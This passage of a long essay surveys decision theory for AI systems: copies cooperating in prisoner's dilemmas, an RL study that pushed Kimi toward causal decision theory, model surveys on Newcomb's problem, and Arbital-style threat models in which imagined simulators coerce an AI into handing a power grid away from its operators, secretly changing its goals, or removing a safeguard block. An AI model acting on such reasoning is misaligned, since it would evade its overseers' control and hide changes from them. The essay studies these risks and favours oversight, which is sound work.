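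Copies of a language model don't always make the same choice, because the model normally picks each word at random from a weighted list. Two copies with the same prompt have the same probability of cooperating, but one may cooperate while the other defects. What an EDT agent should do then depends on what it knows about its own probability of cooperating. If it knows that it always makes the same choice in this game but not which one, its copy is certain to match it, so it cooperates. If it has tested itself and knows that it cooperates exactly 60% of the time, it learns nothing new about its copy from its own choice, so it defects. If it considers every probability of cooperating equally likely, choosing to cooperate raises its estimate that the copy will cooperate from 1/2 to 2/3, which is still below the 75% required for cooperation, so it defects.

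An agent that chooses a policy for both copies avoids this problem. If each copy cooperates with probability *p*, each can expect:

*p*² × 1 + *p*(1 − *p*) × (−1) + (1 − *p*)*p* × 2 = *p*

The best shared policy is therefore to cooperate every time, however much the agent knows about itself.

*Rational Agents Cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma* extends the argument from copies to any two rational players. A replica with different hair would still make the same decision, so the argument only requires that both players decide in the same way, as the essay claims rational players do. This assumes that there is only one rational way to decide, a point on which decision theorists disagree. A CDT agent and an EDT agent might each meet someone's standard of rationality and still choose differently.

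Similarity between different AI models is also harder to judge. Chan (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction in Acausal Mixed-Motive Settings*, studied interactions in which agents influence each other without communicating. One reader replied that willingness to cooperate this way is not enough, because different models would also need other, possibly quite advanced, abilities to succeed.

### Cooperation between programs that read each other

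Agents that can inspect each other have a simpler way to cooperate. In another example from Conitzer and Oesterheld, two charitable funds each have $10,000 to spend. Every dollar spent on fighting global warming gives both funds 2 units of value. Every dollar a fund spends on cleaning its own town's streets gives that fund 3 units and the other nothing. If both spend on the climate, each gets 40,000 units. If both clean their own streets, each gets 30,000. If only one cleans its streets, it gets 50,000 and the other gets 20,000. Subtracting 30,000 from each figure and dividing by 10,000 gives the payoffs in the Kimi game.

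Now suppose that each fund's managers hand the decision to a program, and each program can read the other's source code before it acts. Game theorists call this a program game. The simplest cooperative program has one rule:

- If the other program's code is identical to mine, spend on the climate. Otherwise, clean the streets.

If both funds submit this program, each gets 40,000 units. If one manager submitted anything else, the other program would clean its own streets, and her fund could get at most 30,000. Neither manager can gain by changing programs, so this is an ordinary Nash equilibrium.

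The manager's choice of code causally affects what the other program does, because that program reads the code and responds to it. A manager who follows CDT would therefore submit the cooperative program if she expected the other fund to do so, and no acausal theory is needed. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the copy doesn't read or respond to the agent's choice, so a CDT agent has no similar reason to cooperate.

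The cooperation depends on the programs being unable to change their decisions. If a program could change its decision after the other had read its code, and it followed CDT, it would clean the streets. Reading code also doesn't guarantee cooperation. If one fund submits a program that always cleans the streets, the other can do no better than to submit the same.

The identical-code rule is also fragile, since two programs that behave the same way will fail to cooperate if one contains an extra comment. A more robust program spends on the climate 1% of the time regardless of its opponent. The other 99% of the time, it simulates the opponent's response to it and copies that response. When two such programs play each other, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on. Each level has a 1% chance of ending the chain, so the chain lasts about 100 levels on average. The last level always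 spends on the climate, and every level above copies that decision. An opponent that always cleans its streets gets cooperation only 1% of the time.

Other researchers have designed programs that cooperate only if they can prove that their opponent will cooperate. Löb's theorem, which makes it hard for an agent to trust its successor, helps these programs cooperate. Each program can show that if there were a proof that both cooperate, both would find it and cooperate. The theorem then implies that such a proof exists, so both cooperate.

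Repeated play can also support cooperation without an acausal theory. Suppose two agents play the Kimi game repeatedly, and each cooperates until the other defects, then defects forever. If there is always a probability *g* of another round, continuing to cooperate is worth 1/(1 − *g*) on average, while defecting now yields 2 and then nothing. Cooperating is at least as good if *g* is 50% or more. But some important choices, such as Conitzer and Oesterheld's example of nuclear war, come only once.

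### Why reinforcement learning can favour defection

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning, using a score for each answer as the reward. In August 2026, *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* reported the results of training a model this way on games against itself.

Training used a group-relative method. The model answered each prompt 16 times, and each answer's score was the average number of points it would earn against the other 15. Training then made answers that scored above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely.

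Suppose 12 of the 16 answers cooperate and 4 defect. A cooperating answer gains 1 point from each of the 11 other cooperators and loses 1 point to each of the 4 defectors, so it scores (11 − 4)/15, or about 0.47. A defecting answer gains 2 points from each of the 12 cooperators and nothing from the other defectors, so it scores 24/15 = 1.6. The group's average is 0.75, so training makes defection more likely, and the same happens in every mixed group. If all 16 answers cooperate, each scores 1, and if all 16 defect, each scores 0. In both cases no answer is above average, so the model doesn't change. Because the method never compares these two groups, training doesn't favor all-cooperation even though it scores higher.

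A model that cooperates with probability *p* earns *p* points on average against itself, so this training lowered its average score. One reader took the lower score as proof that the training method was badly broken. The researchers replied that the algorithm improves the model against opponents whose behaviour is held fixed. The trained model would outscore the original if both played the same opponent, although it scores lower against copies of itself.

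Other methods lead to the same result. Scoring answers without subtracting the group's average would make training noisier but still favour defection on average. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), Bell, Linsefors and colleagues studied value-based learners, which estimate how much reward each action brings. They proved that if such an agent explores enough in an environment that responds to its policy as well as its actions, it can settle only on behaviour characteristic of CDT.

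Developers can avoid this by scoring the copies as a team. Suppose each copy's reward is the team's total points, which is 2 when both cooperate, 1 when one does and 0 when neither does. Cooperating then adds a point whatever the other copy does, so even a CDT agent cooperates. Developers could also select between whole models. Keeping the models whose copies score best when paired with each other could favor cooperative ones.

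### What changed in Kimi

The researchers wrote 32 prompts for Kimi K2.6. Each described a one-off game against another instance of the same model with the same prompt. In one, two stallholders at a fair each decide whether to hold their prices or cut them. Others hid the choice in a trivial task, such as naming a number, with points that depended on whether it was prime. None of the prompts used words such as "prisoner", "cooperate" or "defect", but the model reliably recognised the game. Training ran for 70 steps, until the model's behaviour settled.

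At the first step, the model's written reasoning on the stallholder prompt initially favoured lower prices, since slashing pays more whatever the other stall does. It then switched to holding, on the grounds that an identical model would reach the same conclusion. By the last step, the reasoning still mentioned that the opponent was a copy, but as a reason to expect that both would slash.

Training the model to defect also changed its opinions about decision theory, which is more interesting than the defection itself. The researchers asked the model 1,000 times which decision theory was correct, and it named CDT 3.4 times as often after training as before. They also used 130 questions about attitudes from DTBench, a set of decision theory questions for language models. On 24 of them, the model's answer moved from one that only EDT supports to one that only CDT supports, and on 2 it moved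 the other way. If both directions were equally likely, the chance of at least 24 of the 26 changes favouring CDT would be about five in a million. After subtracting the two that moved the other way, about a third of the answers that had favoured EDT alone switched.

Only 3 of the 24 questions were prisoner's dilemmas against copies. Of the rest, 8 involved several parties, 7 a predictor, 3 were stag hunts and 3 were abstract, so the model had learned more than a response to one kind of game.

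The change was far from complete. One DTBench question, on whether the model agrees more with EDT or CDT, first mentions a survey in which users of LessWrong, an internet forum, strongly favoured one-boxing. The model chose CDT 11.8% of the time before training and 25.4% afterwards. Its answers also depended heavily on wording. When the researchers asked whether cooperating in a twin prisoner's dilemma is irrational, the model answered yes in none of 20 samples before training and 18 of 20 afterwards. When they asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in the same game, it never answered yes, before or after training. A model that consistently applied CDT would have answered both questions the same way.

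### How much the Kimi result says about other models

The researchers claim only to have shown that the effect is possible. They designed a very simple environment to produce it with few resources. They think developers are very unlikely to train commercial models on games that so closely resemble the twin prisoner's dilemma. More ordinary training with several agents could produce similar pressure, and developers might do far more of that training, but the pressure would probably be weaker and less consistent. Developers might also override any drift towards CDT by training for the disposition they want. The researchers have no good estimate of how large the effect would be in practice.

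Another difficulty is that some of the defection the training rewarded was not distinctive of causal decision theory. Half of the prompts gave a lone defector 10 points instead of 2. In that game, two copies that always cooperate get 1 point each, but two copies that each cooperate about 56% of the time average roughly 2.5. Even an agent that chose the best policy for both copies would therefore defect often.

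A reader who generally prefers FDT thought that even FDT should probably recommend defection in the training set-up. There is a reasonable case for this, because training strengthened an answer only if it did better than the others in its group. Under the rules in the prompts, each player earned a point if both cooperated, so an agent that cared about those points should cooperate with its copies. But for an agent that cared about which behaviour training would strengthen, one answer could gain only at the expense of others. Another reader suggested telling the model exactly how its answers would be scored, which would help show whether training had changed its view of decision theory or its view of the task.

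Stronger models have so far been less sympathetic to CDT, even though reinforcement learning may tend to favour it. One of DTBench's developers thinks this is because AI companies do not yet do much of the relevant multi-agent training. A model's stated opinions may also reflect mainly the text it learned from, while its behaviour depends more on what later training rewarded.

### Asking models which boxes they would take

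An informal survey from early 2026, *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder*, found that all seven leading models it tested took one box in Newcomb's problem. ("Thirder" refers to an answer to a separate probability puzzle.) Four of the models were American (ChatGPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 and Grok 4) and three were Chinese (DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-Max). In the Kimi study's later samples, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each named FDT as the correct theory 100 times out of 100.

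The survey's method was weak, as its author acknowledges. He asked for each model's "personal" answer, which may have influenced the results. He didn't repeat the questions systematically, and the models' stated confidence varied with small changes in wording. He was also logged into his own account when he questioned two of the models, though he got much the same answers when he tried again anonymously.

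He then asked whether the models would change their answers if the opaque box could hold only $1,001 instead of $1,000,000. Brian Tomasik, a writer on ethics, had suggested this version because the original gives anyone who is unsure about decision theory a strong reason to take one box. Wrongly taking one box costs only $1,000 in the original, while wrongly taking both costs nearly $1,000,000. DeepSeek and Kimi switched to two boxes, Gemini became much less confident, and Qwen declined to give a personal answer.

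The survey suggests that the models that switched were following the money rather than a principle, but this is too harsh. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, EDT gives:

One box: 0.99 × $1,001 = $990.99

Both boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $2,001 = $1,010.01

EDT and FDT therefore both recommend two boxes, as CDT always does. They would recommend one box only if the predictor were right more than 99.95% of the time. DeepSeek did this calculation and switched to two boxes. Grok got about the same figures but kept to one box, which none of the three theories supports at that accuracy. Claude also kept to one box, but it assumed the prediction would be right, in which case one box is worth a dollar more.

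In the smoking lesion problem, every model that answered chose to smoke, though Kimi had little confidence in its answer. FDT recommends both taking one box and smoking, but the models may only have been recalling what people write about these puzzles. One reader of the Kimi study suggested that models say what they expect the user wants to hear. FDT is obscure, so people who ask about it usually like it. A better test is how models behave in games that don't resemble a famous puzzle and have real consequences for their task.

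### Whether designers should want copies to cooperate

Cooperative copies are attractive mainly because they avoid losses neither side wants. If one company's agents all follow CDT, they may fight over shared computers or budgets and all end up worse off. The Kimi researchers worry that these fights could weaken the company's internal security. But copies that cooperate without communicating might also do so against their overseers' wishes, so some readers of the study thought a drift towards CDT could make AI systems safer.

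Cooperation between players can also harm everyone else. In the stallholder prompt, the two copies "cooperate" by keeping their prices high, so their customers pay more. A model trained to slash its prices in that situation has learned to do what competition law is meant to encourage. Designers therefore need to consider who a game affects before they decide that cooperation is the right answer.

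The survey suggests that theories such as FDT build in something like integrity, because they require an agent to consider what kind of agent it is. But an FDT agent cooperates with its copy only because their choices are linked. If it met a trusting stranger who was certain to cooperate whatever it did, it would defect and take the 2 points. Designers can make a system considerate more directly by giving it some concern for others. An agent that values another player's points more than half as much as its own will give up one point so that player gets two, even if it follows CDT.

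An agent that cooperates with copies must also be able to recognise them. Suppose the other player is either a perfect copy or an impostor who always defects, and let *c* be the probability that it is a copy. Cooperating is worth *c* − (1 − *c*) = 2*c* − 1, while defecting is worth 0 against either, so the agent should cooperate only if it is more than 50% sure it faces a copy. Anyone can write "I am another instance of you" in a message, so the claim alone shouldn't make it that confident.

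Copies can get most of the benefits of cooperation without a special decision theory. Those that work for the same person can share a goal, and those that work for different people can often communicate, sign agreements or inspect each other's code. A disposition to cooperate acausally matters most in one-off dealings where none of this is possible. The added benefit is fairly small for current systems, and it is safer for designers to rely on arrangements that the people affected can see and approve.

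Some readers of the Kimi study expect companies to solve the problem anyway, since customers won't pay for agents that sabotage each other. One reply was that commercial pressure would produce only the kind of successor a CDT agent would want, which cooperates when this causally benefits its developer but not for acausal reasons alone. Another participant thought this unlikely because models have already learned about EDT and FDT from their training text, so rewarding cooperation between copies would probably make them favor those theories, just as rewarding defection made them favor CDT.

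Developers who want to preserve a model's cooperative disposition during multi-agent training could tell it to follow the policy it would want all its copies to follow. In the original Kimi game, every copy would then cooperate, and training would have no defecting answers to strengthen. But if a lone defector gets 4 points, the best shared policy is to cooperate only 75% of the time. A model that can't randomise reliably would drift away from that figure, and training would push it towards constant defection. The researchers suggest giving the model an outside source of random numbers. Developers could also instruct it to use CDT during those exercises, hoping it will attribute its defections to the instruction and stop defecting when the instruction is gone. However, this might strengthen the habit instead.

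## Reasoning about distant superintelligences

An AI could reason about agents it will never meet, such as superintelligences in distant galaxies or beings who might be simulating our universe. *Modeling distant superintelligences* advises developers to keep early AI systems from doing this. The article appeared on Arbital, an online encyclopedia where Yudkowsky and others wrote about alignment.

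The page describes four possible failures. A hostile mind that the AI simulates could gain influence over it. The AI could decide that it is probably in a simulation and start serving whoever it thinks is running it. It could give in to blackmail by a being it has only imagined. It could also create and harm conscious beings while modelling an alien civilisation.

The advice doesn't apply to an AI that people have extremely good reason to think is robust and shares their values. There is also little danger from a system too weak to model a dangerous mind or to consider theories such as FDT. For systems between these extremes, following the advice would sacrifice little, according to the page, because no known task requires a limited AI to think about distant superintelligences.

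### A hostile mind inside the AI

To predict what a hostile superintelligence would do, an AI might model one in detail. If the model is good enough to make plans, the AI is running a hostile planner on its own hardware. The planner could try to influence the AI, for example by producing predictions that lead the AI to give it more computing power.

A critic in the discussion below the page was unconcerned, arguing that an AI with that much computing power will already be thinking about how to think. The important question will then be whether it judges its own robustness accurately, and developers have to solve that problem anyway. The reply was that the danger comes from an AI designed to use only a fraction of its great cognitive power. A mind simulated inside that AI could be dangerous even if it were smaller than the AI, because it would not have the same limit on how much of its power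 it used.

The reply describes a real weakness, but an AI can often predict a mind without reproducing it. A weak chess player can predict that a grandmaster will take an undefended queen. Similarly, an AI can conclude that a hostile superintelligence would want more resources without running anything that makes plans. The danger arises when the AI predicts by running something that itself searches for plans.

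### Coercion with 999 simulations

Arbital's *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI*, which Yudkowsky and others last edited in 2016, describes a threat that depends only on what the AI believes about its own situation. The threat does not require a hostile mind inside the AI.

Suppose an AI believes that distant superintelligences run 999 simulations of its present situation for each real instance, and that it can't tell the simulations from the real one. If it thinks it is equally likely to be in any of the thousand, it assigns a 99.9% probability to being simulated.

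Now suppose it must choose between leaving a power grid under its operators' control and handing the grid to an unknown program. Its designers built it to pick whichever act its operators are more likely to approve of afterwards. The real operators would approve only if it left them in control. But the AI believes that the simulators want it to hand over the grid, and that they will show it approving operators only if it does:

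P(approval if it leaves the operators in control) = 0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0 = 0.1%

P(approval if it hands over the grid) = 0.001 × 0 + 0.999 × 1 = 99.9%

The AI hands over the grid because of its own beliefs about the simulators. If it is the real instance, the operators lose control, even though nobody outside has sent it a message or touched its hardware.

The idea is older than the Arbital page. In 2007 Rolf Nelson suggested that a friendly AI might manipulate an unfriendly one this way. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* revisits the idea that people could use simulations to protect themselves from an AI that had taken over, though Soares has argued that they can't.

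### What the coercion requires

The power grid example relies on several assumptions:

- The AI gives equal weight to every instance of itself with the same experiences, real or simulated.
- It expects distant superintelligences to care about our part of the universe and to run the simulations.
- It can work out what they want.
- Its goals or its choices depend on what it believes is causing its experiences.

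In the discussion below Arbital's page, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had drawn attention to the problem, disputes the equal weighting and calls it a critical failure of learning. A system that learns from experience compares many ways of predicting, including some that reject the simulation argument, and should come to favour those that work. An AI that was 99.999% sure of being in a simulation could make tens of thousands of errors before losing that confidence, but Christiano hopes it would learn more generally that it isn't in one after perhaps a hundred false alarms. If it were less confident, it would make few errors, and people could limit the damage by correcting them. Even then, the same belief could mislead every part of the system at once, so the system must be set up so that no small set of errors can cause a disaster.

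The reply was that the AI's belief that it is simulated may not be an error. If the simulations exist, most instances that hold this belief are right. A process that removes only false beliefs would then leave it in place, and the real instance would still act on it.

The assumption that a superintelligence would have a motive to run the simulations depends on its decision theory. One that followed CDT would have no reason to run them, because they can't affect an AI it has no contact with. One that followed FDT might run them, because it would treat its decision as linked to the AI's prediction of that decision. Simulating an AI before it becomes powerful would take very few resources compared with the possible gain, which is everything that AI might later control. The superintelligence would do even better if the AI believed in simulations that nobody had run, but if the AI could detect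 the deception, the superintelligence would have a reason to run them.

An AI has very little evidence about what distant superintelligences want, and some may want opposite things, but this protects it less than one might expect. If 600 of the 999 simulations reward handing over the grid and 399 reward leaving it alone, handing it over has a 60% chance of approval, compared with 40% for leaving it alone. The real instance is only one of a thousand, so even a slight majority among the simulators outweighs it.

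### Weighing stakes as well as probabilities

Designers can do most about the last assumption. Matolcsi (2024), in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument*, imagines an AI called the Oracle that only makes predictions. Humanity must choose between fighting its alien neighbours and giving in to their unjust demands. It asks the Oracle which choice the President is more likely to approve of ten years later. By any ordinary calculation, the President is more likely to approve of fighting. But the Oracle reasons that it is probably in a simulation, and that the aliens' values are more common across the universe than human ones. It expects the simulators to reward it for answering "surrender", so it gives that answer.

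A farmer whose land goes to the aliens objects that nobody would bother to simulate his life just to fool an Oracle. The Oracle agrees that this would be a good argument if the farmer existed. Simulators who want to influence the Oracle need to simulate only what it sees, so it has more reason than he does to think it is simulated. People who follow its advice therefore act on probabilities that would be wrong for them.

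Matolcsi thinks the bigger mistake was to ask for a probability. A decision matters far more if it is real, because it can then shape a large part of the universe, while a simulated decision affects only what the simulators chose to include. Suppose the choice about the power grid affects a million units of value if it is real and one unit if it is simulated. Leaving the operators in control is then worth 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000 units, and handing over the grid is worth 0.999 × 1 ≈ 1 unit. The AI therefore leaves the operators in control, even though it is still 99.9% sure that it is in a simulation.

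With these stakes, the simulators would need to run more than a million simulations for each real instance to change the AI's choice. They might also promise the AI rewards in their own universe, which could be worth more than anything inside a simulation. Matolcsi thinks real decisions would still matter more overall, because the simulators' universe has real decisions of its own.

Weighing stakes protects only an AI that already knows what it values. Some designs have the AI work out who its programmers are and then do what they really want. If it believes that a superintelligence is the true source of the words it receives, it may conclude that its "programmers" want whatever the superintelligence wants. What it considers to be at stake then changes with its beliefs. Arbital therefore recommends thinking twice about any design in which a belief alone could cause a catastrophe. It would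 be safer to make dangerous actions depend on a direct signal that people control, such as a physical switch, because strange beliefs about who pressed the switch would not change whether it had been pressed.

### Blackmail and harm to simulated minds

In Arbital's blackmail example, an AI models a superintelligence that wants only to make paperclips. The AI concludes that the superintelligence will do something terrible unless the AI immediately changes its goals to making paperclips and hides the change from its programmers.

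As with an ordinary threat, a policy of refusing removes the incentive to make the demand if the threatener can predict the refusal. In this case, the AI also has no message to verify and doesn't know whether the threatener exists. It could equally imagine a being that punishes any AI that gives in, and unless it has evidence that one of these beings is more common, it has no reason to obey either. The demand for secrecy is a useful warning sign, because a system that must report any planned change to its goals can't comply without breaking that rule. People also worry about such threats against themselves, but they can't rewrite their own goals in an instant.

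The fourth failure, which Arbital calls mindcrime, is that an AI might model a civilisation in so much detail that the people in the model are conscious and suffer. This requires neither a hostile being nor an unusual decision theory. An AI that compares thousands of possible civilisations could do this on a huge scale without anyone noticing. The same could happen when it models human beings in detail to predict how they will react to a plan, so keeping it from thinking about aliens would remove only part of the problem. Limiting the detail in its models of any mind would cover both cases and make it harder for a hostile planner to appear inside one.

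### The universal prior

In 2016 Christiano argued that simulated beings could influence even an ideal method of prediction. The method uses the universal prior, also called the Solomonoff prior, which assigns a probability to every possible string of symbols:

P(string) = Σ 2^(−length), summed over all programs that print the string

Each extra bit in a program's length halves its weight, so a program that is ten bits longer gets 1/1,024 as much. Someone who has seen 0101 can predict the next digit by comparing the total weight of the programs that print 01010 with that of the programs that print 01011. AIXI weights the environments it considers in the same way. No computer can calculate the prior exactly. The prior also ignores how long a program takes to run, so a short program that simulates a whole universe can have a high weight.

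Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, sets out Christiano's argument:

1. Some short programs simulate universes with simple laws, and intelligent beings evolve in some of those universes.
2. Each such program prints what it reads at some place in its universe. The beings can guess where that is and control what appears there.
3. They want influence in other universes, so they look for places where someone uses the prior to make an important decision.
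4. They work out what that person will observe and print it correctly, so their program keeps its weight.
5. When the important decision comes, they print whatever will lead to the choice they prefer.

When a program predicts well and then starts to mislead, the deception adds nothing to the program's length, because the beings inside the program came up with the plan themselves.

Xu guesses that 10 to 1,000 bytes would be enough to describe a universe that produces such beings. His example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few simple rules. He thinks describing the observations that single out one important decision would take at least a million bytes.

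The beings still have to compete with the honest explanation, in which a program simulates our universe and then uses many bits to pick out the right observer. They gain an advantage by ignoring every place where nobody is using the prior for something important. Xu guesses that they care about only one universe in a million to one in a billion, and only one decision in a thousand. By concentrating on these, they can give each one a billion to a trillion times more weight than if they spread their efforts evenly, which saves about 30 to 40 bits of program length. These figures are guesses, and the conclusion depends on whether the saving exceeds the number of bits needed to describe the beings' universe.

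### Whether the argument works

In *Am I confused about the “malign universal prior” argument?* (2024), the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist objects that beings inside a program can't calculate the universal prior, so they can't simulate anyone who uses it or reason about it well enough to use their influence over it. They could simulate someone who uses a practical substitute, but they couldn't influence that substitute. A practical method would favour programs that run quickly, and theirs has to simulate a whole universe before it predicts anything.

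One reply was that the beings don't need an exact simulation. For example, one of ten experts advising a government can guess which signals its officials trust, and use them to gain influence, without simulating the government. This shows that some manipulation is possible without a full simulation, but not that the beings could predict a particular decision in another universe, with all its history, closely enough to benefit from it.

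Penalising slow programs might also keep the beings out. But Xu notes that a fast program may find and run another program that is less optimised for speed. Another remedy is to choose the version of the prior using obscure historical details, so that outsiders would need a lot of resources to predict which version people will use.

Cole Wyeth, who works on the theory of AIXI, used to reject the argument. He thought that if the prior gave a high probability to being in a simulation, people should take that possibility seriously too, so there was no attack. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), he partly concedes. The universal prior doesn't include the assumption that its user is a physical part of the world. Under this prior, it is therefore surprising that the observations come from a thinking being rather than from a dust cloud or the inside of a star,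 and this needs an explanation. Simulators who care only about thinking beings would explain it. Wyeth compares this reasoning to arguing "I think, therefore God exists".

Wyeth still doubts that the attack would succeed. For it to work, the simulators' universe has to be simple, produce intelligent life fairly early and contain a great deal of computing power. Its inhabitants must care strongly about other universes and may have to coordinate with rival simulators. The person making the prediction must also be able to reason about the simulators. Wyeth guesses that the prior isn't malign in practice, and he isn't sure that the question matters for alignment.

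One participant in the discussion of Wyeth's essay suggested that a better decision theory would solve the problem, because nobody would have a reason to attempt such manipulation on an agent that never acted on it. Another replied that the manipulation doesn't look like a threat to the agent, which just believes that one act will turn out well and another badly. The agent can't adopt a policy of ignoring false beliefs unless it can tell which ones are false. This is the main difference from blackmail, where the agent at least knows that someone is making a demand.

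Nobody uses the universal prior to make decisions, so the argument matters for real systems only if something similar applies to them. According to a review below Xu's essay, any powerful AI is similarly vulnerable if it prefers simple explanations, can reason about which civilisations are likely to exist, and judges hypotheses only by how well they explain its own observations. Such an AI might decide that a simulation best explains why it is itself and not somebody else.

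One reader replied that human motives don't work this way, because concern for the person in front of us usually outweighs an abstract argument. The reader suggested that an AI could similarly stop and consult its supervisor whenever its motives conflict. The reviewer answered that if the AI stopped for every small conflict, it would never do anything. If it ignored small conflicts, it could still act on the simulation hypothesis because that hypothesis seemed overwhelmingly likely.

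Sterkenburg (2026) reports that researchers regularly cite Solomonoff's approach as a possible part of the explanation for modern deep learning. Even if a trained network shared its preference for simplicity, the network would be vulnerable only if it also reasoned well about distant civilisations and let the results override what it had learned from people. Matolcsi finds the basic argument sound but admits that it probably doesn't matter in the real world for now.

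### Keeping the subject out of the AI's mind

Arbital's proposed solution is epistemic exclusion, which means designing an AI not to consider a given subject at all. An AI that never considers distant superintelligences can't simulate them, react to threats from them or follow their orders.

The drawback of this restriction is that a capable reasoner would naturally come across the subject. Anyone who asks why we see no signs of aliens in such a large universe (the Fermi paradox) soon has to consider what advanced civilisations would do. According to Arbital, designers would have to block this question and counteract the AI's reasons for asking it. An AI that can't consider one explanation for what it sees may also put too much confidence in the others. The restriction does little harm to a system that designs batteries but more to one that helps astronomers.

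The subject's boundaries are also hard to define. An AI that studies game theory, reads science fiction or considers whether it is being tested has already done some of the reasoning involved. A test environment is a kind of simulation, and developers may want the AI to understand that it could be in one. Christiano thinks it is futile to try to keep sophisticated systems from considering scenarios that people can imagine, and is much more optimistic about straightforward ways of making those scenarios harmless. Arbital also mentions a less demanding safeguard, an alarm that sounds when the AI begins to imagine distant superintelligences planning to manipulate it, so that people can examine its reasoning before it acts.

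### An AI that distrusts the block

*For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation* (2024) argues that an AI might remove a block on thinking about distant superintelligences. Its example is a superintelligence whose only job is to put two strawberries on a plate, identical down to their cells but not their molecules. This AI values humans but knows that it isn't one, so it wants to verify that its creators are who they seem to be. It has read a Vernor Vinge story in which hackers hunt for a bandit whose delayed replies suggest he may not be on Earth.

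The AI then notices that its thoughts fail in an odd way whenever it tries to relate distant superintelligences to its values. The most likely explanation is that well-meaning people installed a block on these thoughts. But aliens might have already hacked the AI, installed the block to hide the hack, and started posing as humanity. The AI thinks it must rule this out, so it removes the block, and the designers' work is wasted. The essay concludes that it would be better to make the AI able to resist manipulation, though its author admits to having no idea how to do that.

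The AI can't suspect that distant superintelligences installed the block without thinking about them, which the block was supposed to prevent. This story therefore works only if the block is partial. That may be realistic, since designers would struggle to remove every trace of a subject from a system that reads widely. The AI could also start from a vaguer suspicion that somebody has tampered with it, which doesn't require thinking about superintelligences.

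The suspicion itself is weak. A block is evidence of hacking only if hackers are more likely than honest designers to install one. Suppose the AI starts with a 1% probability that someone has hacked it. It thinks honest designers would install this block half the time, since they have discussed doing so in public, and hackers would install it 10% of the time. After it finds the block, the probability that it has been hacked is:

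(0.01 × 0.1) / (0.01 × 0.1 + 0.99 × 0.5) ≈ 0.2%

Finding the block should therefore make the AI less suspicious. The AI should also wonder whether an adversary gave it the urge to remove a safeguard, since an adversary would gain more from removing the safeguard than from protecting the AI against other adversaries. A different estimate of how often hackers install such blocks would change the result, but the story gives no reason to think they are especially likely to do so.

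Even a suspicious AI doesn't have to act alone. If its designers had managed to make it accept correction, it would report the block and leave it in place. It might doubt the people it reported to, but secretly rewriting itself would be a drastic response to a 0.2% chance.

The essay concedes that its argument rests on a single scenario and that there are obvious objections to generalising from it. The scenario does show that a block is unreliable if the AI has both a motive and the ability to remove it, and a self-improving system may acquire both. Designers could reduce the motive by telling the AI that the block exists and why. This would require mentioning the forbidden subject, but a short explanation is much less dangerous than a detailed model of a hostile mind.

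### The cosmic host

Bostrom (2024) comes close to the opposite view in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, arguing that a superintelligence should be able to get along with powerful beings elsewhere and should perhaps defer to them. By the "cosmic host" he means whatever entities have preferences and agreements that dominate at the largest scale of existence, which could be simulators, advanced civilisations, other superintelligences or gods.

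Bostrom thinks a cosmic host probably exists because it could exist in several independent ways. If we are in a simulation, somebody is running it. If the universe is infinite, or one of very many, advanced civilisations almost certainly exist. Humans might also create a member of the host.

The host's members may have developed shared norms, either because advanced minds come to want similar things or because they predict one another and coordinate. People could have selfish reasons to respect these norms, since the host might treat them according to how they behave, but they could also have moral reasons. Bostrom compares humanity to a traveller in a sleeping compartment whose companions all want the window open. The traveller may have a moral reason to leave it open, even if strong enough to insist on closing it.

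Bostrom concludes that people should design any superintelligence to be a good cosmic citizen, cooperative and modest, though the norms might let it use some resources for its own purposes. A superintelligence could work out the norms better than people can, so the host may want us to build one and may dislike delays that raise the risk that nobody ever does. Bostrom is less worried about a leading developer pausing for six months to check its safety measures than about a global six-month moratorium. Competitors would eventually catch up with the developer, whereas support for a moratorium could grow and make it permanent. If a delay didn't raise the risk that superintelligence is never built, he thinks the host might prefer people to solve alignment first.

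Bostrom and Arbital disagree partly about timing, since Bostrom is describing what a superintelligence should become as it matures and Arbital's advice is for earlier, more limited systems. But they also disagree about design. If an AI aims to follow the host's norms, its goals depend on what it believes about distant superintelligences, and this dependence makes the coercion possible. Matolcsi points out that all possible simulators, whatever their values, would like us to give power to an AI that estimates what simulators want and then serves them. Bostrom comes close to describing such an AI in his extreme case, a superintelligence that would shut itself down if it concluded that the host preferred it not to exist.

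Bostrom could answer that following legitimate norms isn't the same as being manipulated, just as obeying a country's laws isn't the same as paying a blackmailer. This answer helps only if the AI can tell a widely shared norm from the wishes of whoever runs the most simulations. He doesn't explain how it would do this, and building an AI that defers to the host would be risky until someone can explain it.

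*What can we say about the cosmic host* (2026) breaks Bostrom's case into a series of assumptions, each building on the last, that ends with the claim that a superintelligence could discover the host's preferences. According to the paper's summary, three assumptions need better support. They concern what would motivate advanced AI, whether aliens would be rational and expansionist, and whether such different minds would come to think alike. If any of the three is wrong, the host may still exist, but an AI would have no reliable way to learn what it wants.

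Current models generally don't favour deferring to the cosmic host. *ECL pilled models write constitutions for ASI* (2026) gave leading models scenarios with three possible answers, including one that favoured the host. Almost all ranked that answer last, with Google's Gemini as the exception. The study also tested whether constitutions expressing some belief in the host would shift the models' answers. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were among those whose answers shifted least. One constitution moved Gemini 3 Pro 15 percentage points away from the host. These are stated opinions about imaginary cases, so they don't show how a much more capable system would respond to an argument it found convincing.

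### Norms without simulations

Andrew Critch, who proved the bounded version of Löb's theorem, thinks the usual stories about distant agents rely too much on simulation. In *Acausal normalcy*, he argues that two civilisations could reach agreements with less computation by reasoning about each other than by simulating each other. If each simulated the other simulating it, the process might never end, but a short proof can refer to itself without this problem.

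His example is Payor's lemma, a relative of Löb's theorem. Let *x* be "everyone supports this norm", and write □ for "it is provable that". The lemma says that if the system proves □(□*x* → *x*) → *x*, then it proves *x*. The proof takes six lines:

1. *x* → (□*x* → *x*), which is true by logic alone.
2. □*x* → □(□*x* → *x*), because whatever follows from a provable statement is also provable.
3. □(□*x* → *x*) → *x*, which is the assumption.
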